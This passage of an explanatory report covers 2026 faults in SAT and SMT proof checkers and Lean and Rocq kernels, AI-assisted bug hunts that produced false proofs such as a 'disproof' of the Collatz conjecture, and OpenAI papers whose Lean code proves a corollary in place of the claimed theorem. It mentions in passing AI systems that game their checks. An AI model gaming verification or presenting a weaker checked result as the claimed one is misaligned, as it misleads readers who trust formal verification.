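Their checker was an ordinary program that could have had bugs, so Cruz-Filipe and his co-authors wrote one in Coq and proved that it accepts a proof only if the clauses have no solution, whatever errors the proof file contains. Coq then converted the checker into an OCaml program. They rebuilt the case proofs, which grew to 389 terabytes in GRIT, and the verified checker accepted all of them after 2,608 processor days. The verified checker could not handle the initial simplifications. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) solved this problem with LRAT, which covers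 the moves that GRIT lacks.

A reader no longer has to trust the solver, the splitting program or drat-trim, but still has to trust Coq, the conversion to OCaml, the compiler and the computer. The 19 lines also have to express the right question.

### Competitions and verified checkers

The annual SAT Competition gave solver developers a practical reason to produce such proofs when it began to require them. In 2013 it required proofs in its tracks for certified "no" answers and accepted several formats. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) reports that every entrant had chosen a format based on the simple test above, and that the organisers then settled on DRAT alone. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) records that by 2020 they required proofs from everyone in the main track.

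An earlier version of SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* disqualified a solver that wrongly reported that a problem had no solution only if another solver had shown that one existed. The error could therefore go unpunished if every other solver failed on the problem or made the same mistake. The SAT Competition rules for 2026 disqualify a solver for an incorrect proof, even if its answer is right. Checking proofs can be slow, however. Chen (2016), in *Fast Verifying Proofs of Propositional Unsatisfiability via Window Shifting*, reports that checkers could not finish some of that year's competition proofs within 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

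How far a proof can be trusted depends on the checker, and in November 2026 Philipp reported faults in three widely used ones. One, lrat-check, accepted an empty clause that cited no earlier clauses, so it would "verify" that a solvable problem had no solution. Another, drat-trim, treated numbers with a leading zero as base 8, so it read −010 as −8. Given a file requiring variable 8 to be true and variable 10, written "010", to be false, it found a contradiction that wasn't there.

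Philipp found some of these faults by comparing the checkers with formally verified ones. Verified checkers used to be much slower. The 2016 checker from Coq ran out of time on 20 of 280 test proofs, and on the rest it took about 2.8 times as long as drat-trim, including preparation. Philipp's new verified LRAT checker is as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single thread and takes 38% of the time with eight threads. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the checker and its correctness proof. Humans reviewed the specification but not the checker or the proof.

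That proof initially didn't cover the last step, printing the verdict, so a version deliberately altered to print "verified" for every rejected proof still passed verification. Philipp then had the agents extend the proof to the code that chooses which verdict to print, but the few lines that write it to the screen must still be trusted without proof.

### Wrong answers from SMT solvers

SMT solvers are much larger than these checkers. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5, the successor to CVC4. Most of what is known about SMT solvers' error rates comes from fuzzing.

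The most productive campaign used a tool of only 212 lines. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, took existing formulas and replaced one operation with another that accepts the same kinds of input, such as "=" with ">". They gave the result to both Z3 and CVC4 and looked for disagreements. One of their formulas was

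2a/a = a/a = 1.

Z3 answered that the formula has no solution. That would be right in ordinary arithmetic, but the standard language for SMT solvers lets division by zero take any value, so setting a = 0 and 0/0 = 1 solves it.

In a year they reported 1,092 bugs, and the developers confirmed 819, including 184 that produced wrong answers. Before fuzzing campaigns on Z3 began, people had reported fewer than 150 wrong-answer bugs in it over more than three years. Until then, most such bugs in SMT solvers were found through the programs that used the solvers.

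Other campaigns built their tests differently. YinYang, an earlier tool by Winterer and others, fused pairs of formulas so that the right answer was known in advance. STORM cut formulas into fragments and recombined them, and it found 29 critical bugs in seven solvers (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020, *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing*). Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, had GPT-4 read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate pieces of formulas. They then inserted these pieces into old formulas that had triggered bugs before.

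| Campaign | Wrong-answer bugs in Z3 | In CVC4 or cvc5 |
|---|---|---|
| YinYang (2020) | 25 | 5 |
| STORM (2020) | 21 | 0 |
| Operator swaps (2019–2020) | 157 | 27 |
| Once4All (2025) | 3 | 1 |

The counts include both wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers. A wrong "yes" is usually less dangerous, because substituting the solver's assignment into the formula exposes the error. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a case in which Z3 wrongly answered "yes" to a formula containing a cosine and returned values that did not satisfy it. This was one of 18 bugs that Z3's developers confirmed during a six-month testing campaign. The cvc5 developers confirmed 19.

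The drop from 157 to 3 may mean that earlier campaigns had removed the errors that were easy to find, but the campaigns differed too much in length and method for their counts to measure improvement in the solvers. Once4All ran about ten million tests, and 35 of the 45 bugs it reported were crashes. Most of the bugs it found were in development versions and had not reached users, but three in Z3 had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

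New features bring new errors. Philipp asked Z3 for a subset B of {0, 1, 2, 3} that contains 0 and whose union with itself has four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} works, but every version of Z3 he tried reported that no such set exists, including one with recent corrections to its reasoning about sets. Comparing solvers doesn't always expose errors. Boolector and an older version of Bitwuzla both mishandled the same rule about local names and gave wrong answers, much as Mathematica and Maple had given the same wrong integral.

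### The misplaced check in cvc5

In early 2026 the company TBTL found a wrong "no" from a part of cvc5 that people use to verify security software. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how the error appeared while the company was testing NAVe, its verifier for zero-knowledge programs. These programs let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, and some protect large sums in cryptocurrency. They calculate in a finite field, which here means using remainders after division by a very large prime.

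Such programs often break a number into binary digits, b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ and so on. If each of the n digits is 0 or 1, the total can't exceed 2ⁿ − 1. The split solver, one of cvc5's two finite-field solvers, used this fact as a shortcut and answered no when it found that such a sum equalled a constant of 2ⁿ or more. But it didn't first check that every digit was 0 or 1. That check came a few lines later in the code, where it controlled a different step.

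TBTL reduced the failing case to one equation, 2w₀ + w₁ = 4, which has many solutions, such as w₀ = 2, w₁ = 0. The split solver treated w₁ and w₀ as the two digits of a binary number, compared 4 with 2², and reported that the equation had no solution. One such equation could make the solver reject a much longer formula.

NAVe and the open-source version of Picus, another verifier, both use the split solver. They use it to check whether any input breaks a required property, so if the solver wrongly reports that none does, an unsafe program could pass as safe. TBTL presented this as a risk and did not name any program that had wrongly passed. CirC and CertiPlonk, two other tools for zero-knowledge programs, also rely on cvc5, but TBTL did not list them among the split solver's users. The fix moved six lines of code, and cvc5's developers adopted it on February 27, 2026.

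A checkable proof of cvc5's "no" answer would probably have exposed the error. The proof would have had to show that w₀ and w₁ were each 0 or 1, which the equation does not imply.

De Moura has admitted that ordinary users still come across wrong results in Z3, and he points out that tools built on it add further faults. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, is an example. Philipp knew of three faults in the version he used, each of which lets Verus accept a false claim about an ordinary program. One makes Verus treat two different expressions as equal. Z3 correctly solves the problem it receives, so even a perfect proof of its answer would not reveal the mistake. Errors can also enter after verification. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* warns that if the compiler for Dafny, another verification language, produces wrong code, the guarantees proved about the original program no longer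 apply.

### What SMT proofs still leave out

An SMT proof has to justify facts about numbers and other objects, such as that x > 0 and x < 0 can't both hold, as well as the true-or-false reasoning. Some of these facts have short certificates. For example, if x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 3, adding the first two gives x + y ≥ 4, which contradicts the third. Solvers also rewrite a formula before they start, and a complete proof has to cover every rewrite. An SMT proof can't use all of DRAT's rules, because DRAT allows some clauses to be added that don't follow from the others. This is unsafe when variables stand for statements about numbers, since arithmetic can connect statements that look unrelated.

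Z3 can produce proofs, but Shah and colleagues describe them as coarse and incomplete, with some Z3 features not covered. Producing them can also slow Z3 down. On 11,674 Dafny queries, Z3 solved 98.0% within a minute when it wasn't producing proofs and 66.5% when it was. On queries from F*, another verification language, the difference was only 0.1 percentage points. All the queries came from projects that people had already verified with Z3, so its high scores without proofs were expected. Even when solvers produce proofs, program verifiers don't check them.

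cvc5 produces more detailed proofs in a format called CPC, which has its own checkers. A user who wants Lean's kernel to check them can use *Lean-SMT* (2025), which translates each step into Lean. The format had over 662 rules, and Lean-SMT's library of theorems covered 163, chosen to handle the most common kinds of goal.

*Extending DRAT to SMT* (2024) proposed a less demanding method called eDRAT. The solver writes a DRAT-style proof and marks the facts about numbers or other objects, which specialised checkers then test separately. Sundance, a new solver by Shah and colleagues with only 13,612 lines of code, produces an eDRAT proof with every "no". Their checker accepted every proof in their evaluation except one, on which it ran out of time. But the checker can use other SMT solvers to confirm the marked facts, and those solvers must then be trusted again, though on smaller questions.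 The format also can't record most rewriting, so it suits solvers like Sundance that do little of it.

Philipp found a different problem with Sundance. An SMT file can add constraints temporarily and then withdraw them, but Sundance ignored the withdrawals. When the only contradiction involved a withdrawn constraint, Sundance answered that the constraints had no solution and supplied a proof. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof, which was valid for the constraints Sundance had used but not for the ones the user had asked about. A checker can catch this error only if it reads the original file and compares the proof's assumptions with it, as Philipp's separate checkers for SMT proofs do.

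For those checkers, his agents extended Z3 to write a detailed certificate. Any step that Z3 can't justify appears as a hole, and the checkers reject every proof that depends on one. The checkers certified all 3,726 "no" answers that Verus needed for 20 pieces of software. This took about as long as Verus's own run, including the time to check how Verus had translated its questions for Z3. But three of the 20 were the checkers themselves and the rest were small examples from the same project, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code. The method can't yet certify answers that involve text strings, Z3's built-in reasoning about arrays, or any rounding of decimals other than the usual rounding to the nearest value.

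## False proofs accepted by Rocq and Lean in 2026

A mistake almost anywhere in an SMT solver can produce a wrong answer, but in a proof assistant a soundness bug has to be in the kernel or in something the kernel relies on. People used to find such bugs in Rocq about once a year. Between July 22 and September 14, 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least eight in and around its kernel, and AI models had helped find all of them.

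People usually demonstrate a soundness bug in Lean or Rocq by getting the kernel to accept a proof of False, a statement that by definition has no proof.

### How often kernels used to fail

Rocq's rate of about one soundness bug a year is high for a proof assistant. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, counts about one a decade in that system. He traces several of Rocq's bugs to the part of its kernel that handles recursive functions, which are defined in terms of themselves.

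Lean had a soundness bug in its kernel's arithmetic in 2022. De Moura cites it as a case in which an independent checker exposed a kernel error. Paulson wrote in July 2026 that he had never come across such a case.

These figures count only the bugs that people found. A kernel may have contained more, because before 2026 few people had the time or skill to search one thoroughly.

A kernel can fail because its rules allow a contradiction or because the program applies the rules incorrectly. Mathematicians have good reasons to trust Lean's rules. As Hales explains, Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 that ordinary set theory translates into a type theory of the kind Lean uses. A version of that type theory also translates back into set theory with added axioms, which say that some very large infinite sets exist. Mario Carneiro later showed that Lean's own rules are free of contradictions exactly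 when this extended set theory is.

*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer match between Lean's rules and the extended set theory. The two prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. So if Lean accepts a false statement about whole numbers, either the extended set theory proves it too or the program has a bug, and a bug is much more likely.

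### Stérin's search for contradictions

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for soundness bugs in several proof checkers. Experts gave it hints, and the search took about 72 hours of computing. The model produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and three in separate checkers for Lean proofs, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean. It found none in Lean's own kernel.

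The hints make it hard to compare the systems using these numbers, which put Lean's kernel at the top and Rocq at the bottom. A good hint directs the model to a weak spot, so it doesn't have to search the whole program. The number of faults it finds therefore depends on what the experts know about each system as well as on how many faults the system has. Rocq dates from the 1980s, and its developers keep a public list of its past soundness bugs, so an expert has plenty of material for a hint. The model could find no faults in a kernel that is equally faulty but less familiar to the experts. A fair comparison would need hints of the same quality for every system, or no hints at all, and equal time on each.

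The seven faults in Rocq were real regardless of the hints. Finding no faults in Lean's kernel was much weaker evidence, because it showed only that one model found none in a limited search.

### Why a second checker was supposed to be enough

De Moura argued the same month that Lean's users could rely on the variety of its checkers. If a false proof exploited a fault in the official kernel, the other checkers would accept it only if they had the same fault. That seems unlikely when different people write the checkers in different languages.

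The main independent checker was nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, is written mostly in Lean and follows the official C++ kernel closely. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean probably shares some of the kernel's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation".

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs Lean checkers on a shared collection of test files. Every checker should reject the files that contain invalid proofs and accept those that contain valid ones. In some corner cases either verdict is acceptable, so two checkers can disagree without either being wrong. A checker may decline a test because it lacks some feature of Lean, and this does not count as an error.

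The site ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and then by how fast they check Mathlib. A set of 141 small tests covers the features of Lean's logic one at a time, which helps people writing a new checker. The organisers particularly want more invalid proofs to use as tests.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 22, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The kernel failed to reject leftover variables, meaning variables that are never introduced, in a less common kind of definition. For example, x is a leftover variable in "x + 0 = x" but not in "for every x, x + 0 = x". The kernel did check for leftover variables in ordinary definitions and theorems.

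According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the gap, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. People who followed the official advice to export suspicious proofs and recheck them separately were safe.

Three days later Ramana Kumar, a researcher in formal verification, published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The procedure in the conjecture starts with any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive computer searches had found no exception.

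Kumar's file had no unfinished steps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. The official notes credit him with discovering the bug, so he was apparently testing the checkers rather than claiming to have settled the conjecture.

On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day.

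Lean's kernel was missing a check on some definitions of new data types. Users define a type in Lean by listing the ways to build it. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by another list. A definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as when a family tree is defined as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. The kernel turns a nested definition into a simpler one before checking it. If the definition had an unused parameter, this step removed it, and the kernel never checked what the author had supplied for that parameter.

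Nanoda did examine those parameters. Its own fault was failing to check a name attached to expressions that pick out one part of a larger object. Jeremy Chen had reported that fault, and Bailey's project had fixed it about a week before Gopinathan's report. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would therefore have rejected Kumar's file on the day he published it.

Kumar's file exploited both faults at once. He thought it was a coincidence that the nanoda report had appeared so recently, but could not rule out that the AI model had seen it. Breitner suggested that several people found bugs at around the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available.

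An ordinary user would not have run into the Lean fault by accident, because Lean normally processes a definition before sending it to the kernel, and this earlier stage would have caught the bad parameter. Triggering the fault requires a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. But unlike Hulin's fault, this one still worked after export. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warns that it got past even comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking suspicious proofs, and tells users to update nanoda as well as Lean.

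### More faults in August and September

Lean's developers then asked for help finding other bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI ran an AI system that specialised in cybersecurity on the kernel, and it turned up six more programming mistakes. Two of these were not known to allow false proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) classifies the other four, along with the two July bugs, as follows:

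| Where the fault was | Soundness bug? | Survived export? |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover variables in one kind of definition (Hulin) | Yes | No |
| Unused parameters in nested types (Kumar) | Yes | Yes |
| Leftover variables elsewhere | Possibly | No |
| The system that divides Lean code into modules | Yes | No |
| Recognising types that may count as statements | Yes | Yes |
| Names that clash with the kernel's internal names | Yes | No |

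Nanoda caught all six mistakes that Selsam's system found. The developers also added checks unrelated to any known bug, so that a future mistake would be more likely to cause an error message than a false theorem.

The search continued through August, and de Moura wrote a second postmortem on the 24th. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) reported fixes for three more soundness bugs, which AI systems had found by trying to break the kernel. With the five definite cases in the table, that makes eight in less than eight weeks, compared with Rocq's earlier rate of about one a year.

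People probably found more faults in Lean's kernel that summer because they searched harder and had better tools, not because the kernel had got worse. Lean4lean had the same nested-type fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the official method, so the fault was probably already there in March, when Stérin's model searched the kernel and found nothing. The old rates for Rocq and Isabelle may also be underestimates, because they come from earlier searches, which were less thorough and used weaker tools.

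Most Lean projects specify the exact version of Lean they use, so a project from June keeps running a kernel with the old faults until its owner updates it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.37.0-rc1 (2026-11-18)* (2026) lists six new releases between July 22 and September 24. Using an old kernel hardly matters for an honest proof, because the author would have had to exploit a fault deliberately, but if nobody has read the proof, it is a good reason to recheck it with a current version.

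### Two checkers with different faults

The Collatz case showed that de Moura's March argument was wrong as he had put it, because Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the same false proof even though they did not share a fault.

A false proof can get past both Lean and nanoda even when their faults are unrelated, because one file can exploit a different fault in each. An honest mistake is very unlikely to produce such a file, but someone trying to get a false proof past both checkers can search for one.

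De Moura concluded afterwards that checking with an independent kernel still works, because a false proof needed two distinct bugs to get through. The evidence supports this claim, which is weaker than the one he made in March. Nanoda's current version would have stopped Kumar's file, and it stopped everything Selsam's system found. But the Collatz case leaves three practical problems for anyone who relies on several checkers.

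Once a developer publishes a fix, anyone who wants to attack older copies can read about the fault. Users who update Lean but forget to update nanoda have much less protection than they think. Lean's developers responded by following nanoda's changes daily and making it run by default on their public checking site.

The number of checkers can also be a misleading measure of safety. On July 25 a user could have run the official kernel, lean4lean and a slightly old nanoda, and each would have had a fault that Kumar's file could exploit. Lean4lean would have added almost no protection, because its fault was copied from the official kernel.

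Finally, the argument depends on the second checker having few faults of its own. Stérin's experiment had revealed two in nanoda four months earlier. A second checker can be useful without being better than the first, but people have to search it for bugs just as thoroughly.

Reactions outside the project were often less measured. Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena in November, says some people think a paper accompanied by Lean code must be correct, while others think soundness bugs and AI systems that game their checks have made Lean's acceptance of a proof nearly worthless. He rejects both views and thinks Lean code written by AI is useful evidence once people have run the right tests on it.

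### How much belongs in a kernel

Paulson published a response on July 30. He thinks Lean and Rocq risk soundness bugs by putting so much into their kernels, but he wrote that he wasn't gloating, since people have found such bugs in Isabelle too and might find a terrible one tomorrow.

Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining new types of data, including nested ones. Isabelle's most widely used version has no such rules in its kernel and instead constructs everything from a few basic principles of logic. Paulson, borrowing a joke from Bertrand Russell, compares postulating what you want to theft and constructing it to honest toil.

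Constructing the natural numbers shows the work involved. Suppose we have an infinite collection with a starting element 0 and an operation "next" that never returns to 0 and never gives the same result for two different elements. For any set S of these elements, let F(S) consist of 0 and the next element after each member of S. If S is part of a larger set T, then F(S) is part of F(T). A general theorem says that any F with this property has a smallest set S for which F(S) = S. Here, that set contains 0, the next element, the next after that, and so on, and nothing else. It is the set of natural numbers, and proof by induction works because it is the smallest such set.

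Every step is an ordinary theorem that the kernel checks. If the program that automates the construction has a bug, the kernel rejects a step and the user sees an error message. In Lean, the corresponding code is part of the kernel, and a bug in it led to a false theorem in July.

Paulson admits that this way of working is as laborious as breaking rocks. To define a recursive function, the software must first prove that the function's calls to itself eventually stop, and then that a function with the required behaviour exists. In the 1980s he did something similar by hand for an earlier type theory, but found that the accepted solution was to add a new rule. Years later someone wrongly cited his paper as having added one. For users who care most about soundness, he recommends two other members of the same family, HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that comes with a proof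 of its own correctness.

The July fault supports Paulson on this point, because it was in code that Isabelle keeps outside its kernel. The difference between one bug a year and one a decade also supports him, though it would be more convincing if people had searched Isabelle with AI as thoroughly as they have now searched Lean.

Paulson goes further and blames the storing of proofs, arguing that only logics that store them seem to need such large kernels. But storing proofs does not require a large kernel. Metamath, another proof assistant, stores every proof in full, and people have written checkers for it in a few hundred lines.

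Storing proofs also gives protection that Isabelle's design lacks. After the Collatz case, some people suggested that Lean should restrict metaprogramming, the feature that lets a user's program send definitions to the kernel. De Moura called this misguided. An attacker could write Lean's compiled files directly or change the computer's memory while Lean is running, and neither requires metaprogramming. The kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, in a separate process if necessary, and a separate process can check a proof only if the proof has been stored. Milner's design, which Isabelle uses, relies on the programming language to protect the kernel, and an attacker who can alter the program's memory can bypass that protection.

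Paulson's argument is better on what to put in a kernel, and de Moura's is better on proofs from untrusted authors. A system could follow both by keeping its kernel small and exporting its proofs. Lean seems to be moving partly in that direction, since Arthur Adjedj, who is renovating the official kernel, is also working on simpler ones.

### Hales on reliability and the amount of AI-written code

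Hales, who spent years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, cares most about mathematics being consistent and reliable. In an October 2026 essay, he considers whether Lean is reliable, beginning with Werner's translations between set theory and type theory. These translations give reason to trust Lean's rules, but they could not have prevented the Collatz case, which de Moura attributed to a mistake in the implementation rather than a flaw in the theory.

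The essay also shows how quickly the amount of proof that the kernel must check is growing. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has about 500,000 lines and took about 20 work-years, or 25,000 lines per work-year. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had produced in 11 days. That is nearly 1.2 million lines a day, which would have taken about 47 work-years at the Kepler project's rate.

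The comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because AI code can be long-winded. An AI company called Math Inc. produced about 500,000 lines for a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, later pruned to about 200,000. Even so, people can't read code as fast as AI produces it. When people wrote every line, the author had at least seen any strange metaprogramming in a proof. Now the kernel may check a proof that no person has read, so a fault that honest authors would never run into becomes a practical concern.

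Hales reports that Jared Lichtman, who launched a project in September to translate all known mathematics into formal code, asks people to imagine the next trillion lines.

### Faults outside the kernel

Some false proofs don't involve the kernel. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean 4.33.1 displaying its usual blue check marks beside a very short proof of the theorem. The security company Trail of Bits had found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of reviewing code.

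Lean functions have a mathematical definition, which the kernel uses, and a compiled version, which runs much faster. The two should always agree, but for one function that extracts part of a string, they gave different results on certain extreme inputs. Most proofs are unaffected because the kernel doesn't use the compiled version. But Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts the result without a proof, so anyone who uses it is trusting Lean's whole compiler as well as its kernel.

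Lean records this extra trust. When Trail of Bits asked for the axioms behind its theorem, Lean listed the three standard ones and a fourth from `native_decide`, which showed that the proof depended on compiled code. A kernel fault is more serious because it may leave no such trace.

Lean's developers proposed a partial fix about 90 minutes after the report and adopted it within about three hours. It prevented the function from reading the wrong part of the computer's memory. Another contributor removed the remaining disagreement between the two versions five days after the report. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the fault.

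An earlier case concerned the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. In April, a post on kirancodes.me described a weekend experiment on lean-zip, a file-compression program with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. A Claude agent tested the program with standard tools after the proofs and documentation had been removed. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, which could write data beyond the memory reserved for it, and this fault was in every version of Lean up to then. The agent also found a way to make lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified, stop working.

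Lean4lean and con-leche are written in Lean and depend on the same runtime, though nobody has reported a false proof accepted because of the memory error.

### The state of the checkers in late 2026

Carneiro's lean4lean project, the main effort to verify a Lean kernel at the time of the Collatz case, sets out Lean's rules formally and aims to prove that the lean4lean program follows them. By August 1, its proof of consistency did not yet cover the types that users define by listing how to build their values, and the July fault was in that part of the program. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the fault when he reached that part. Carneiro could not have finished the proof, because the statement he was trying to prove was false.

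In October, de Moura expected the verification of lean4lean to be complete within a few months. Because lean4lean closely resembles the official kernel, it is a poor second checker. But the resemblance also makes the verification more valuable, since a mistake that Carneiro finds in lean4lean's method is likely to be in the official kernel too.

Claude models, supervised by Breitner, had meanwhile written con-leche, the kernel with a completed consistency proof. When Adjedj changes the official kernel, Breitner makes the same change in con-leche and repairs its proof. If a change introduces a hole, the repair should fail. Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, as con-ron, and used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's method.

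Late in November, the Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of the same program. The languages included COBOL, Fortran and TeX, which is a typesetting system. Fifteen rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Nine accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six. The rest accepted none but declined some of the tests or failed to finish them. The five checkers that come with Lean did as follows:

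| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 97 | 150 | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | 97 | 148 (2 declined) | 16.0 minutes |
| lean4lean | 97 | 143 (7 rejected) | 40.3 minutes |
| con-leche | 94 (3 declined) | 144 (6 declined) | 17.0 minutes |
| con-ron | 94 (3 declined) | 144 (6 declined) | 9.6 minutes |

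None of the five accepted an invalid proof. The tests include the Collatz exploit, so lean4lean no longer has that fault. Its seven false rejections include a 1.5-gigabyte proof about the equations of fluid flow, which the official kernel accepts. A user who saw only lean4lean's verdict might wrongly conclude that the proof was flawed.

A checker with a perfect score has none of the faults that people have already thought to test for. The Collatz tests were added to the collection only after Kumar had exploited the fault. Unlike any collection of tests, Con-leche's consistency proof covers invalid proofs that nobody has thought of yet.

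Lean 4.35.0, released on October 12, added a single command that exports a project and rechecks it inside a sandbox. Its strictest mode runs all five checkers, and de Moura asks users to report any disagreement between them.

The command has trouble with the largest projects. Mathlib's 2.5 million lines produce an export file of 5.9 gigabytes, and the official kernel needs 9.9 gigabytes of memory to check it. An AI-era proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million lines. If file size and memory use grow in proportion to the number of lines, its file would be about 120 gigabytes and checking it would need about 200 gigabytes of memory. People in the Lean community are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, which would mean files of over 2 terabytes. De Moura says that current external checkers can't handle developments this large. His team is developing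 a more compact file format and a way for external checkers to recheck only what has changed.

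## OpenAI's October 2026 papers: when the checked statement differs from the claimed one

A proof can pass every checker that comes with Lean without proving what the accompanying paper claims. Comparing proofs with papers became a large task in October 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers in one day, many of them with Lean code.

### The release and its conflicting counts

On October 6, OpenAI put 722 papers on GitHub. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average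 result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, and nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. Levent Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis superseded this result in November.

Sources disagree about how many of the papers had Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, on Xena, puts the share at around 45%, and also mentions 290 theorems with code, which would be 40% of 722. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, count 162 papers that Lean had verified. Leech and colleagues found a complete Lean certificate for 42%. Konstantin Kakaes writes in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that about a third of the results had formal proofs.

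These figures probably measure different things at different times. DeMillo and Lipton's 162 is 22% of the papers but 44% of the 372 problems, which is close to the 42% that Leech and colleagues counted four days after the release. Buzzard wrote five weeks after the release, and OpenAI had said it would keep adding formalizations. He also counted code that covers only part of a paper. His 45% may be a share of problems too, since 45% of 722 papers would be 325, not 290. The 290 is the most useful figure because he also describes what the code proves.

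By October 10 OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Buzzard attributes the three retractions to a sign error and notes that none of the three papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean code protects a paper. More than half of all the papers had no Lean code, so if a single error caused all three retractions, it was more likely than not to occur in papers without Lean code, even if Lean code made no difference.

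### A corollary in place of the theorem

For about 38 of the 290, or 13%, Buzzard found that the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had supplied code with each paper but had never claimed that the code stated the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were finished and included whatever it had. On the same day, theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous mathematician, named the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture about describing shapes algebraically, as a probable example.

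Buzzard's own example is paper 194, on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960. Multiplicity measures how badly a shape fails to be smooth at a point. For a curve through the origin, it is the lowest degree of any term in the equation, so the smooth curve y = x² has multiplicity 1 there and the sharp-pointed curve y² = x³ has multiplicity 2. Algebraists study the neighbourhood of a point using a local ring, which has its own multiplicity. Lech conjectured that if one local ring extends another in a well-behaved way (called "flat"), the larger ring's multiplicity is at least as large as the smaller one's.

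Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's conjecture in every dimension and with no restriction on the kind of numbers involved. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture itself. Buzzard calls that "already an impressive achievement", but a reader who saw "verified in Lean" beside the paper's title would think that the conjecture had been proved in Lean.

A simpler case shows how large the difference between the checked and claimed statements can be. If every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, because subtracting 3 from the odd number leaves an even number above 2. A Lean proof of the three-prime claim now exists, but it doesn't prove the two-prime claim.

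OpenAI stores the statement of Corollary 5.4 in a folder called ComparatorChallenges, which suggests that it serves as the trusted statement for Lean's comparator tool. If so, comparator could correctly report a match because the trusted statement is the corollary, and a person would have to open the paper to notice that the claimed statement is different.

According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed by October 10 that the formal statements in the collection matched the papers. There was more reason to trust the zeta function result than most, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI had repeated the check of its proof. By November 12, Buzzard had figures for the papers whose code proves less than the main theorem. But for many papers, nobody had systematically run the tests he recommends, which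 begin with comparing the formal statement to the paper's. He had no reason to think that any of these papers would fail.

### A written proof and its Lean counterpart

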